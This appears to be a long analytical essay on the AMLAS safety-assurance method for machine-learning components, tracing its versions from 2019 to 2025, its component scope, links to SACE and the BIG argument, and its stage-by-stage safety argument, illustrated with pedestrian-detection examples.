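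The figure of 0.98 also needs justification, as does the choice of accuracy as the measure. Accuracy counts mistaking an adult for a tree the same as mistaking an adult for a child, although Picardi and colleagues, in the preceding example, had asked for these errors to be distinguished.

The amount of testing also matters. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 0.98 would classify 149 independent images correctly slightly less than 5% of the time, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049. A tester would therefore need at least roughly 150 images without an error to be 95% confident that the model meets the requirement, and more if there were any errors. But pictures taken through the same damaged lens are not independent where scratches are concerned. A thousand of them provide a lot of information about one scratch and very little about a scratch of a different shape or in a different place, so the laboratory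 would have to damage many lenses.

So the process makes a vague requirement testable and gives the resulting evidence a place in the argument, but the engineers still have to justify the numbers.

### What was unfinished in 2020

Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that much of the work remained. They described generating ML requirements as an open challenge. They wrote that the requirements should come from a rigorous analysis of the system's hazards and risks, and should take account of how critical and novel the application is and how much autonomy the system has. Their process did not include a method for doing this.

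They had also concentrated on the model, although its performance depends on the system around it. For example, a hospital's choice of scanner could greatly change how well a diagnostic model works. The system's design also matters, because a model with a backup does not have to be as reliable as one without.

Deployment was the least developed stage. Picardi and colleagues drew a wider system argument with claims that engineers integrate the model safely, monitor it and manage its updates, but they did not work out how to support these claims. They expected much of their future work to focus on deployment.

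Finally, nobody had yet shown that the process was effective. An evaluation was under way, mostly with industrial partners in healthcare, the car industry and manufacturing. It included laboratory experiments, largely on historic and synthetic data, and pilot applications in which the model ran in shadow mode alongside conventional technology and human decision-makers. The paper contains no results.

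### How version 1 filled the gaps

The AMLAS guidance followed twelve months later. In outline, the three versions compare as follows:

| | 2019 pattern | 2020 process | AMLAS version 1 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model performs as well as a benchmark | The model satisfies its ML safety requirements | The component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it |
| Process | None | Five stages | Six stages with 17 activities |
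| Argument patterns | One | A main pattern and a general confidence pattern | One for each stage |
| Artefacts | Context and evidence for the claim | Named in a diagram | 34, lettered A to HH |
| Link to the wider system | The clinical setting, as context | System safety requirements, as an input | A scoping stage with its own argument |
| Deployment | Not part of the pattern | Outlined, with the detail left for later | A full stage with three activities |

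Hawkins and colleagues added a new first stage, safety assurance scoping, to address the problem of system context. Engineers must describe the system, its environment and the component before deciding which safety requirements the component has to meet. The requirements can then take into account safeguards such as a backup from another component or a clinician who checks the results. The main claim therefore now concerns the component within its system.

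Scoping may have been a late addition. In their instructions for generating data, Hawkins and colleagues number model development as stage 3 and verification as stage 4, and elsewhere they refer to tests of the integrated component as stage 5. These numbers are wrong for version 1 but correct for the 2020 process. A few misprints are weak evidence, but they suggest that the team drafted at least part of the guidance around five stages and then added scoping as the first.

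Stage 2 now covers the ML safety requirements. Engineers can validate them by having domain experts review them, or by simulating a system whose component meets them and checking whether the system is safe. Performance and robustness requirements are now compulsory, whereas in 2020 both properties were desiderata for the model. Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome.

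Engineers must also analyse how the model's outputs could go wrong and report any new kinds of failure to the people responsible for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues gave the derivation of requirements a definite place in the process and added a check on its results. They did not provide a procedure for setting a number such as 0.98, so the open challenge of 2020 was only partly met.

The guidance on data is much more specific than before. Engineers write a report explaining why data with the specified properties should make a safe model possible, and log their decisions as they gather the data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 classes of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign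 in light rain early in the morning. Few practical systems can have complete data, so the team has to identify such gaps and explain why they do not matter.

The 2021 guidance no longer includes the general confidence pattern of 2020. Only the data pattern still divides the argument by desiderata. In the learning pattern, engineers argue from the internal test results and from their choices of model type, settings and process. In the verification pattern, they argue from tests, proofs or both. These patterns are easier to fill in than a single pattern for every artefact because they already specify the evidence. For example, three claims in the learning pattern cite the model development log, the successor to the log introduced in 2020.

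Deployment has become a full stage. Engineers predict how the model might fail in use and record this in an erroneous behaviour log, so that they can design the system to cope. For example, if another object hides a pedestrian from the detector for a few frames, the system can assume the person is still there. The engineers then test the whole system in realistic scenarios, such as driving through a roundabout or stopping at a red light. They repeat this process whenever they install an updated model, which addresses one of the three claims left unsupported in 2020.

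The argument about deployment is still incomplete. It includes a claim that the system's observed behaviour continues to satisfy the safety requirements during operation. Hawkins and colleagues say a complete safety case would need evidence for this, and refer readers to the Body of Knowledge for further guidance.

The lettered artefacts solve the problem that Picardi and colleagues started from. Of the 34, six are blank patterns and six are the finished arguments. The other 22 are the descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs and results that the arguments depend on. There are misprints here too. The instructions for the last activity repeat the inputs and output of the verification argument, so a team that followed them exactly would produce that argument again instead of the deployment argument.

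### Reviewers and early users

Twelve people reviewed a draft of the guidance before its release in February 2021. They included Sean White of NHS Digital, Roger Rivett, who had retired from Jaguar Land Rover, and two researchers from Dstl, the defence laboratory. The reviewers were well qualified but not entirely independent. One of the Dstl researchers was Ashmore, and two other reviewers, Simon Burton and Lydia Gauerhof, had worked with Habli and Hawkins on the confidence arguments of 2019. Gauerhof had also written a 2020 study of pedestrian detection with four of the AMLAS authors, and several examples in the guidance come from that study.

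Version 1 does not report results from the shadow trials and laboratory experiments of 2020. Hawkins and colleagues asked readers to try the process and report their experiences.

In one of the later applications that Paterson and colleagues describe, Festor and colleagues used AMLAS for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressor drugs for patients with sepsis. They had significant difficulty defining the scope and the ML safety requirements because the illness and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what an unsafe treatment would look like and how the model could contribute to it. These difficulties arose in the two stages that have no counterpart in the 2019 survey, which suggests that the York team was right to add those stages and that they remained difficult even with the guidance.

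Borg and colleagues applied the method to an emergency braking system for cars. They too stressed context and safety requirements, and found that AMLAS helped them repeat and refine their work systematically. Paterson and colleagues cite this as an independent study. A team that included Hawkins applied all of AMLAS to a satellite-based wildfire alert and built the argument around the hazards of missing a real emergency and reporting a false one.

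One application uncovered a hazard that the team had not identified at the design stage. During the deployment of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, staff encountered cases in which it correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team had to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis, which is the starting point for stage 1.

These studies show that people outside the York team can use AMLAS and that it directs their attention to sensible questions. As Paterson and colleagues describe the studies, none tested whether AMLAS makes systems safer than another method would. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning. They also report that AMLAS has supported an international document on AI in road vehicles and guidance from Dstl and the National Health Service, both of which had supplied reviewers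 for the draft.

### The journal version of 2025

Paterson and colleagues' 2025 account in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* has the same six stages in the same order, with a pattern for each. The most visible change is the use of a single example, a stop-sign detector, throughout. The examples in version 1 came from many different systems, so readers could not follow one requirement from beginning to end.

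The example also shows some practical compromises. The imaginary team needs pictures of British road signs but has a data set from Germany, so it has to find and remove the signs that do not apply in the UK. It has too few pictures of certain wildlife warnings, so it merges them into one class to balance the data. The team also wants samples for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. The categories that Paterson and colleagues list allow up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each sign. The team finds that it has too few pictures in heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

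Another part of the example concerns formal verification, which can sometimes prove that a network's answer will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues objected that such a result hardly helps anyone judge which real disturbances a system can withstand. Hawkins and colleagues repeated the point in 2021, noting that a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06 gives little information about how a network will behave in rain.

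In the 2025 example, ε stands for the amount of fog. The engineers use a tool called DeepCert to find the fog level at which the detector stops meeting its requirement. In an illustrative graph, that level is 0.5. If the fog in normal operation never reaches it, they can argue that the detector is robust enough. They still have to establish how thick a fog of 0.5 is on a real road. Paterson and colleagues also warn that proofs of this kind do not yet work for networks as large as many used in industry.

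Only the deployment stage has a new structure. It now has four activities, which brings the total across all stages to 18. Engineers first record their assumptions about the hardware, software and operating environment. They then check the actual hardware and software against this record, test the integrated component and write the argument. The erroneous behaviour log is gone, and the new log of assumptions now has its letter. There are 36 artefacts, lettered A to JJ.

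This makes the stage narrower in one respect. In version 1, the deployment argument had to show that the system would respond acceptably to the model's predicted errors. Paterson and colleagues still want the wider system to have ways to recover, such as switching to another component, but the new pattern has no separate claim about recovery. The pattern does include a claim that engineers will manage any violation of the assumptions throughout the system's life.

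Paterson and colleagues give more attention to monitoring. They distinguish online monitoring, which checks the running component against its safety requirements, from offline monitoring, in which people look for wider changes that might make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Their example of offline monitoring is the prostate cancer system, where the hazard would have been missing from the analysis even if every component met its requirements.

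Paterson and colleagues list three questions that are still open: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify the data desiderata from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the requirements and the verification evidence remain valid in use. Picardi and colleagues had left versions of the first and third open in 2020. The second concerns relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, the four properties of data from the 2019 survey. Every version of AMLAS has used these properties, but there is still no settled account of how much of each a safe component needs.

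## Why the method covers one component and not the whole system

How good an ML component has to be depends on the system around it, but AMLAS leaves most of the analysis of that system to other people. Hawkins and colleagues write that its scope "is limited to the ML component". In the same introduction, they describe AMLAS as a whole-system approach because safety considerations are meaningful only in the context of the wider system and its use. The two statements are compatible because of what passes between the component's safety case and the system's.

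System safety requirements come from outside the method. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts to write them or derive them from regulations. The requirements must specify how much risk is acceptable, and engineers can base that limit on an existing system's performance, a standard, or the views of people who know the setting well. The hazard analysis must also identify the specific component failures that could contribute to harm, such as a detector missing a pedestrian for so long that the car brakes too late.

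The finished argument then supports a claim in the system's safety case. In 2020, Picardi and colleagues used their argument about the model to support a claim that engineers acceptably manage the component's contribution to the system's safety. That claim in turn supports others about the whole system.

Some requirements have to go back to the system's engineers. For example, nobody can tell from the trained model whether a detector will meet a requirement to respond within a tenth of a second, because its speed depends on the hardware. Hawkins and colleagues want the argument to identify any allocated requirement that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover, so that the system safety process can deal with it.

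### Assumption A1.1

The first AMLAS pattern includes an assumption, A1.1, that the safety requirements allocated to the component are the right ones. Hawkins and colleagues consider it important to show that this is true, but they assign the work to the system safety process. The safety case for the overall system should contain the full argument and evidence for the requirements, so the team building the component may rely on A1.1 without justifying it themselves.

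This division is sensible if a car manufacturer buys its detector from a supplier, who may not know how quickly the car brakes or where the manufacturer intends to sell it. But the supplier's safety case is then only as good as someone else's analysis, which the supplier may never see.

A1.1 also differs from assumptions that a system can check while it is running. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it becomes too dark. But no sensor can detect a badly chosen requirement. Even the daylight example depends on the driver being able to take over in time. That is a claim about the whole system, and the Foundation's 2016 review had warned against taking it for granted.

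### The pedestrian crossing

Hawkins and colleagues use a pedestrian crossing to show how a requirement on the whole car becomes a requirement on a model. The car must identify pedestrians at the crossing. When it is 50 metres away, its object detection component must therefore identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

They give the 50 metres as an illustration and do not derive it, but a derivation would involve the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 35 metres. That leaves it 15 metres, or about two-thirds of a second, to detect the pedestrian, decide to stop and apply the brakes.

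On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 m/s² and need about 62 metres to stop, which would be too far even if the detector found every pedestrian at 50 metres. The detector would meet its requirement, and the only fault in the component's safety case would be that A1.1 was false.

The next step is to restate the requirement for the model, which takes in an image and draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the objects it finds. Each box must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, the model's box can be up to 22 wide and 55 high.

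This limit is weak by itself. A model that drew no boxes would satisfy it, as would one that drew boxes of the right size in the wrong place. Hawkins and colleagues therefore give further example requirements. The component must locate the specified feature to within five pixels in every frame and identify any person present in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do this in all the lighting conditions expected in operation, whatever the person's pose.

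The pixel limit depends on the car too. With a camera that has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of five pixels at 50 metres puts the pedestrian about 25 centimetres to one side of their true position. With a wider lens, at 500 pixels, the error is half a metre. An engineer who changes the lens has to check the requirement again, even if the model stays the same.

How reliably the car detects pedestrians also depends on how it uses the detector's output. In another example from the guidance, the model has to be right in 80% of frames, and the car decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result over several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. But a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge is likely to be just as hard to see in the next frame, so the real improvement would be smaller.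 Measuring that improvement requires testing the whole detection process.

The 10% limit and the requirements that refine it come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), which Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi wrote with three colleagues. The study gave the AMLAS team a worked example of how to translate a situation on the road into properties that engineers can measure in an image. The guidance reuses that translation but does not justify the particular numbers for a real car.

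### The reasons the authors gave

Hawkins and colleagues say they left out the correctness of the allocated requirements because another process already deals with it. They direct readers to existing documents such as ARP4754A, a guide to developing civil aircraft systems, and UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. They did not publish a detailed defence of limiting the method to one component. Picardi and colleagues had also described their pattern as covering a single component and placed system safety activities outside their paper's scope.

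*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller explanation. It argues that established safety principles apply to autonomous systems too. Engineers still have to look for single points of failure, for example, but they need additional methods for ML and for decisions made by machines. The paper also describes a gap between safety engineers and most ML practitioners. On this view, it made sense to concentrate on the part of the system that existing methods handled least well. Five of the paper's ten authors also wrote AMLAS, so it is good evidence of how the group thinks, although it appeared three years after the guidance.

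*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also observes that work on a tightly defined problem, such as the study of pedestrian crossings, can provide stronger and more detailed evidence. The paper is describing research on AI safety cases in general, so its observation supports the choice to cover one component but doesn't show that this was the original reason for it.

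### The precedent of modular safety cases

York researchers had been dividing safety cases into parts long before AMLAS. In his work on compositional safety cases, Kelly treats a large argument as a set of modules. Each module supports claims that other modules can use and depends on claims that other modules support. Engineers agree on these connections much as programmers agree on the interface between two pieces of software.

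The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a group of aerospace companies, applied modular safety cases to aircraft, and Hawkins co-wrote some of its papers. The group was concerned about the cost of changing a system. If a safety case is a single argument, a small upgrade may force engineers to re-examine most of it. If the argument is divided into well-chosen modules, they should only need to revise the module for the part they changed, as long as it still supports the claims the other modules rely on.

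An ML component suits this arrangement because developers may retrain it often. If a team retrains the pedestrian detector with more pictures taken in the rain, the team has to produce new evidence about the data and the model, but the analysis of the car's braking distance can stay as it is, provided the new detector meets the same requirement. The AMLAS top claim connects the two safety cases.

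The AMLAS boundary closely resembles those in modular safety cases, and Hawkins knew both methods well, but the guidance does not present it as an application of modular safety cases, so the influence is an inference. AMLAS also records its most important dependency as an assumption, A1.1. In modular GSN, engineers can use an "away goal" to refer to a claim supported in another module, which shows readers where to find the supporting argument. A team using AMLAS has to make that link itself, and if it forgets, A1.1 can remain unsupported.

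### Arguments that started from the system

Other researchers were working on system-level arguments at the time. In *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019) reported interim work for Dstl by a consortium led by the engineering company Frazer-Nash. They wanted to determine which kinds of safety argument can and cannot be made about autonomous systems whose behaviour is nondeterministic or emergent. They considered both the properties of ML techniques and wider attributes of the system, and deliberately kept the arguments generic.

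Emergent behaviour is a good reason to start with the system. It arises from interactions, such as those between a detector, a route planner and other road users, so testing the detector alone may not reveal it. But a generic argument about a whole autonomous system has to cover so much that it can include little detail on, for instance, how to choose test images.

Bloomfield and colleagues published *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* in January 2021, a month before AMLAS. The templates came from Adelard, the consultancy that led the TIGARS demonstrator for the York programme, and they too covered the system as well as its ML. The York team thus had system-level work available, some of it from an organisation that its own programme was funding. It chose to cover one component when it knew of other options, though it has not published a comparison of them.

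### Accurate outputs that cause harm

Safety engineers commonly object that safety is a property of systems, so a component can do exactly what its developers intended and still cause an accident. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) makes this point precise by classifying the ways a component's output can contribute to a hazard, according to whether the output is accurate and whether developers expected such behaviour. The scheme has separate thresholds for accuracy and safety, because accuracy concerns how far an output is from the correct or optimal answer, while safety depends on what the system can tolerate.

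One example is a car that keeps to its lane by measuring its distance to the lane markings. Roadworks have left old markings on the road, and the training data contained nothing similar. The component locates the old markings correctly and measures the distance to them accurately, but the car drifts into the next lane.

The other example is a collision avoidance component for an unmanned aircraft, trained by reinforcement learning. It has learned that banking left can be a good way to avoid a collision. But when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. The component may still bank left because that scores best by the measure used in training. If the human pilot of the other aircraft banks right as required, the two aircraft turn towards the same side and may collide.

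AMLAS could help with the lane markings because it requires engineers to describe the operating environment and specify data that cover it. A team that knew about roadworks would therefore need to include old markings. Smith and colleagues attribute this kind of hazard partly to known conditions that developers left out of the training data. But if nobody working on the system had thought of roadworks, the omission could go unnoticed in every later activity.

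The problem is harder for the aircraft. If the allocated requirement is only to avoid collisions, without reference to the rules of the air, A1.1 is false and the component's argument rests on a mistake. Tests of the integrated system in realistic scenarios might reveal this, but only if they include a head-on encounter.

A component cannot be shown to be safe in isolation, and AMLAS does not claim otherwise. Its top claim is that the component meets particular requirements in a particular environment. During the scoping stage, added in 2021, engineers must consider the system's architecture and the people who supervise it, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They also pass newly discovered failure modes back to the system safety assessment. A manager or customer could still mistake a completed AMLAS safety case for approval of the whole product.

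Relations between components can also cause trouble. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to demand less of an ML component if a non-ML component backs it up. If the backup is instead a second neural network trained on the same pictures, both networks may miss the same unusual pedestrian, so the two together may be little better than one. Each could still have a sound safety case, because neither case has to show that the networks fail independently. The system's safety case has to show that, although much of the evidence lies in the components' training data.

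### SACE and the system's safety case

York published its own system-level method, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), in 2022, a year after AMLAS. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, Hawkins explains that SACE "sits above" AMLAS and that the ML safety case fits into the system safety case engineers build with SACE. Before SACE was published, AMLAS users had to obtain their system requirements by some other method.

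McDermid and colleagues describe eight phases. For the crossing, engineers would first define the conditions the car is meant to operate in, including its roads, speeds and weather. They would then look for hazardous scenarios, such as a person stepping onto the crossing during heavy rain. Next they would write a safe operating concept, which describes how the car should stay safe in normal and difficult conditions, and turn it into requirements for the whole car. In the fifth phase they would break the design down to the detector, where AMLAS would begin.

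The other three phases cover the effects of failures such as missed detections, what the car does outside its intended conditions, and verification of the whole system. Engineers can return to earlier phases as the design changes.

The engineers would consider the wet road before they reached AMLAS. They could require detection from further away, or have the car slow down in the rain. At 60 km/h, the car would travel 11 metres in the same two-thirds of a second and about 35 metres under the weaker braking, so it could stop within 50 metres. Slowing the car would require no change to the detector, so a team looking only at the detector might never discover that option.

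Two further methods help engineers derive the requirements for individual components. Engineers use SAUS (safety assurance of understanding) to find errors in sensing and perception that could give the system a false picture of its surroundings and lead it to make a dangerous decision. With SADA (safety assurance of decision-making), they look for decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect. SADA applies to the aircraft that banks left, since it may have located the other aircraft exactly.

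Together, these methods let engineers produce the evidence that A1.1 needs, but they do not settle how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is imprecise on this point. They also reported in 2024 that people had more experience of using AMLAS than SACE. SACE, which has to justify the assumption, was therefore less tested than AMLAS, which relies on it.

### The BIG argument and general-purpose models

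In March 2025, Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a larger structure that includes both SACE and AMLAS. It weighs safety against other ethical principles, connects the technical claims with social and engineering ones, and bases the treatment of AI on established safety practice. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, McDermid described the argument as a step in integrating such methods.

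The BIG argument has four parts. One concerns ethics, including how to justify trade-offs to the people affected. The part on system safety builds on SACE, and the part on models trained for a specific purpose builds on AMLAS. The last part covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Four years after AMLAS appeared, four of its authors kept the method limited to the machine learning component and built more of the argument around it.

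Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the system it will finally operate in. Such a model gives AMLAS no starting point, because without a particular system, engineers have no system hazards to analyse and no requirements to allocate to the model. A1.1 therefore has nothing to refer to.

Developers of the most capable models have therefore looked for other claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests arguing that a current model lacks the capabilities to cause catastrophic harm, with tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence. For a more dangerous model, developers could argue that their safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause such harm.

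Habli and colleagues consider this work essential but think it tends to mix facts about a model with assumptions about society. They discuss a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. In their view, the model alone cannot cause the harm, because that also requires a person who wants to cause it and has the necessary materials. That is true, but a company that releases a model to millions of people cannot analyse every user's circumstances. It may have to make a claim about the model's capabilities before anyone knows how people will use it.

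In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Habli also objects to a proposal to divide the safety case for these models into components such as a "pretraining safety case", because the steps in developing a model affect one another and a safety case should evaluate the system as a whole. This criticism would apply to AMLAS if engineers used its component argument alone, but it has less force when that argument supports a system safety case, as Hawkins and colleagues intended.

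An organisation can give a general-purpose model a fixed function after the developer has trained it. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, its engineers can identify hazards, such as a summary that omits an allergy, and set requirements for the model. But AMLAS also calls for evidence about the training data and the choices made in training, which the hospital did not control and the developer may not disclose. The developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities are unlikely to measure how often the model leaves out an allergy. The BIG argument can include both kinds of evidence, but Habli and colleagues describe the existing templates for general-purpose models as preliminary, and the hospital would still have to decide whether its own tests could compensate for what it does not know about the training.

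## Why the argument is built stage by stage

When a team uses AMLAS to write the safety case for a single component, it writes part of the argument at the end of each stage, from the evidence that stage has just produced, and joins the parts together. Engineers could instead wait until the developers have finished and tested the model, then write one argument from whatever records exist.

Picardi and colleagues gave several reasons for their staged process in 2020, and later York publications added others. None of these publications compared the process with writing a single argument at the end, and no published source appears to record the York team weighing the two options.

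### How the parts join

In the patterns by Hawkins and colleagues, the six arguments form a hierarchy rather than a chain in the order of the stages. The scoping argument is at the top and divides into development and deployment. The development branch leads to the requirements argument, which claims that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the component's safety requirements and that the model satisfies them. Each ML safety requirement then becomes the top claim of a verification argument, which rests on tests, proofs or both.

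The data and learning arguments connect to this structure at assurance claim points attached to the data and the model. They give reasons to trust the data and model behind the verification results. If the data argument is weak, the model may still meet its requirements, but a reader has less reason to believe that it does.

A team that uses AMLAS therefore also finishes with one connected argument. AMLAS is distinctive because it divides the argument by lifecycle stage and has engineers write each part when its stage ends. An argument can be divided this way without being written in stages. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, draw a single argument with branches for the specification, the data, the design, the test performance and the model's operation. The branches resemble the AMLAS stages, and AMLAS is one of the paper's sources.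 In Burton and Herd's process, however, developers repeat a loop of data collection, training, evaluation and safety analysis until they have enough evidence to form the argument.

### The published reasons

Picardi and colleagues wrote that engineers can develop the case "incrementally", with each phase contributing its own artefacts. This matters most for evidence that nobody can recover later. For example, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a log entry in which developers record that they set a classification threshold to keep false positives below a certain number. A year later the threshold will still be in the code, but the team may have forgotten the reason for it. The verification log also has to record how the team kept the verification data away from the developers, because nobody can tell by testing the finished model whether a developer saw them.

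Engineers can gather other evidence after a model is finished, by running new tests, measuring its speed or reviewing its requirements. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes a safety case for a component of a small autonomous vehicle, the Quanser QCar. The paper applies only three AMLAS stages, to a component that already existed. It focuses on hazard analysis, ML safety requirements and validation of the deployment, all of which people can study after a component is built.

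Developers could also keep good logs without anyone writing an argument at the time, so the need to capture evidence is a stronger reason for keeping records by stage than for arguing by stage. But a team that starts the argument early can also notice that some evidence is missing while they can still obtain it.

Picardi and colleagues also expected each stage to reduce the chance of failure in the next. The 2025 work on reinforcement learning gives examples of the wasted effort this could prevent, such as training a model before discovering that the requirements were inadequate or the operating environment too broad. Correcting a requirement on paper plausibly takes less work than collecting a new data set, but neither publication measures the effort saved. Some faults are also hard to find before there is a model to test. Paterson and colleagues expect verification to expose conditions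 in which the model violates its requirements, which may lead the team to change the robustness requirements and gather more data.

Independence is a weaker reason for staging. The 2020 process separated development from assurance, and Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of separation to match how critical the model is. This separation can range from using data gathered at different hospitals to having a different organisation verify the model. A single argument written at the end would still allow it, because independent testers could give their results to whoever writes the argument. Staging does help with timing, since someone has to set the verification data aside before the developers settle on a model. But safety engineers who have spent months writing favourable arguments about the data and the training may find it harder to reject the model than a reviewer who first sees the case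 when it is complete.

The last reason is that the process follows existing practice. In the same passage, however, Picardi and colleagues quoted a complaint by Marcus and Davis that good engineering practices for trustworthy AI were "currently largely absent". Developers already produce data, models and test results in roughly this order, which probably makes the method easier to adopt but does not make the argument more convincing.

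Paterson and colleagues came closest to explaining why the argument is divided into stages. They wrote that established assurance methods do not apply to ML components because the ML lifecycle has stages, such as data management and model training, that ordinary software development does not, and that new methods must therefore consider those stages explicitly. This is a good reason for the argument to cover data and training, but it does not require dividing the argument, since Burton and Herd's single argument covers them too.

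### Lifecycle artefacts in place of design levels

The stage-by-stage structure may also come from the York team's background in software safety, though this is an interpretation and the team has not published it as a reason. In York's earlier software arguments, engineers showed at each level of a design that the requirements had kept their original intent.

Nobody writes requirements for the layers of a neural network. Burton and colleagues discovered the body-part channels in their pedestrian detector only after training. An argument about such a network has no detailed design to work through, so it needs other intermediate steps between a requirement on the car and a test result.

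In AMLAS, the artefacts of the lifecycle provide those steps. After the ML safety requirements, engineers write data requirements and must justify the claim that data meeting them will preserve the intent of the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues observe that people in machine learning often treat requirements as implicit in the data, which is consistent with this reading.

The parallel is limited because a programmer can implement a detailed software requirement directly, whereas a data requirement does not determine what a model will learn. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data can make it possible for a model to meet its safety requirements but cannot guarantee this alone. The argument therefore also needs evidence from verification that the model meets them.

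### A detector that misses pedestrians at night

A hypothetical example shows what staging changes in practice. Suppose a car's detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians in every lighting condition the car will encounter, including at night. The verification data contain 4,000 pedestrians, 3,600 in daylight and 400 at night. The detector finds 3,492 (97%) of those in daylight and 280 (70%) of those at night.

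The detector's overall score is 3,772 out of 4,000, or 94.3%, which would pass if the requirement applied only to the total. But it applies to each lighting condition, so the detector fails. The verification team tells the developers that the failures occur at night, without showing them the pictures, and the engineers look for the cause. There are at least three possible causes.

The data may be at fault. The AMLAS guidance includes a data requirement for samples from all times of day, and it lists four conditions: sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads, and urban street lighting. If the engineers see from the validation results that nearly all the night pictures come from city streets, the requirement was right but the data did not satisfy it. The team has to collect night pictures from rural roads, validate the new data and correct the data argument. The developers then train another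 model, and the verification team tests it.

The data may instead be adequate, but the developers may have chosen the wrong model. Perhaps they compared several candidates by overall accuracy and rejected one that did slightly worse by day but much better at night. In that case, they can return to that candidate without collecting more training data.

The camera may also record almost nothing on an unlit road, which no amount of data or training will solve. The engineers responsible for the whole car could add a sensor that works in the dark or restrict automated driving to daylight, as in the AMLAS example of a car that returns control to its driver in the dark. Most of the argument around the model would then have to change, even if the model itself stayed the same.

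| Argument | Too few rural night pictures | Wrong candidate chosen | Camera fails in the dark, so the car is limited to daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Stands | Stands | Revise the environment and the allocated requirements |
| Requirements | Stands, but must refer to the new data and model | Stands, but must refer to the new model | Revise and validate again |
| Data | Revise | Stands, apart from any new verification data | Check against the daylight requirement |
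| Learning | Revise | Revise | Check against the daylight requirement |
| Verification | Revise | Revise | Revise, with tests at dusk |
| Deployment | Write for the new model | Write for the new model | Must cover light monitoring and the return of control |

Whenever the developers produce another model, the verification team should also collect new night pictures. The developers have not seen the original 400 pictures, but they have learned something from the results. If they keep submitting models until one passes on the same pictures, that model may have passed partly by luck.

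With a single undivided argument, the team would still need the same new pictures, training and tests. But if it had not yet written the argument, it would have nothing to revise, which is an advantage. A team that needed five attempts would write its argument once, whereas a team using AMLAS might have to revise its data, learning and verification arguments after each failure.

The disadvantage is that the finished argument might include the final success, a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians at night, but omit the four failed models and how often the testers had used the same pictures. An assessor would need to know both before deciding how far to trust the 95% figure.

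If the failure appeared after the single argument was complete, the engineers would have to find every claim that depended on the night data. Good cross-references would make this easy, and a staged argument with poor ones could be as hard to update as a single argument. Much of AMLAS's benefit therefore comes from its lettered artefacts, which let engineers trace the effects of a change.

A single argument can also be organized by hazard instead of by lifecycle stage. One branch could contain everything about pedestrians at night, including the requirement, the training pictures, the test results and the light sensor. In an AMLAS safety case, this material is spread across all six arguments, so a reviewer worried about night driving has to gather it.

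### Objections to the stages

Much of an AMLAS argument concerns how people worked, and a careful process can still produce a bad detector. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this by basing the claim that the model meets its requirements mainly on verification evidence, which concerns the model itself. They add that, as with traditional software, it is also important to assure the development process. In the night example, a score of 70% would still be too low, however well the team kept its log. The objection is stronger for rare events, where there may be too few test cases to show much and the team has to rely more on its process.

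Errors can also pass from one stage to the next. If the description of the operating environment omits unlit roads, the ML safety requirements may omit them too, and so may the data requirements. Because the same data requirements apply to all three data sets, the verification data could also lack the pictures that would reveal the mistake. The argument for every stage could then look complete even though the car would be unsafe on an unlit road.

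Burton and Herd likewise argue that gaps in a specification directly affect the choice of training and test data. They identify an even more basic gap in pedestrian recognition, where nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Their suggested remedies include requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and restricting the environment more tightly.

A single argument could contain the same omission, so the omission is not a reason to prefer one. But staging may make it harder to notice, because six approved arguments can look like six independent checks. The best protection within AMLAS is the verification team's search for realistic failures, provided the team looks beyond the conditions in the written requirements. Burton and Herd add an outer loop, in which observations from operation can lead the team to revisit its requirements and argument.

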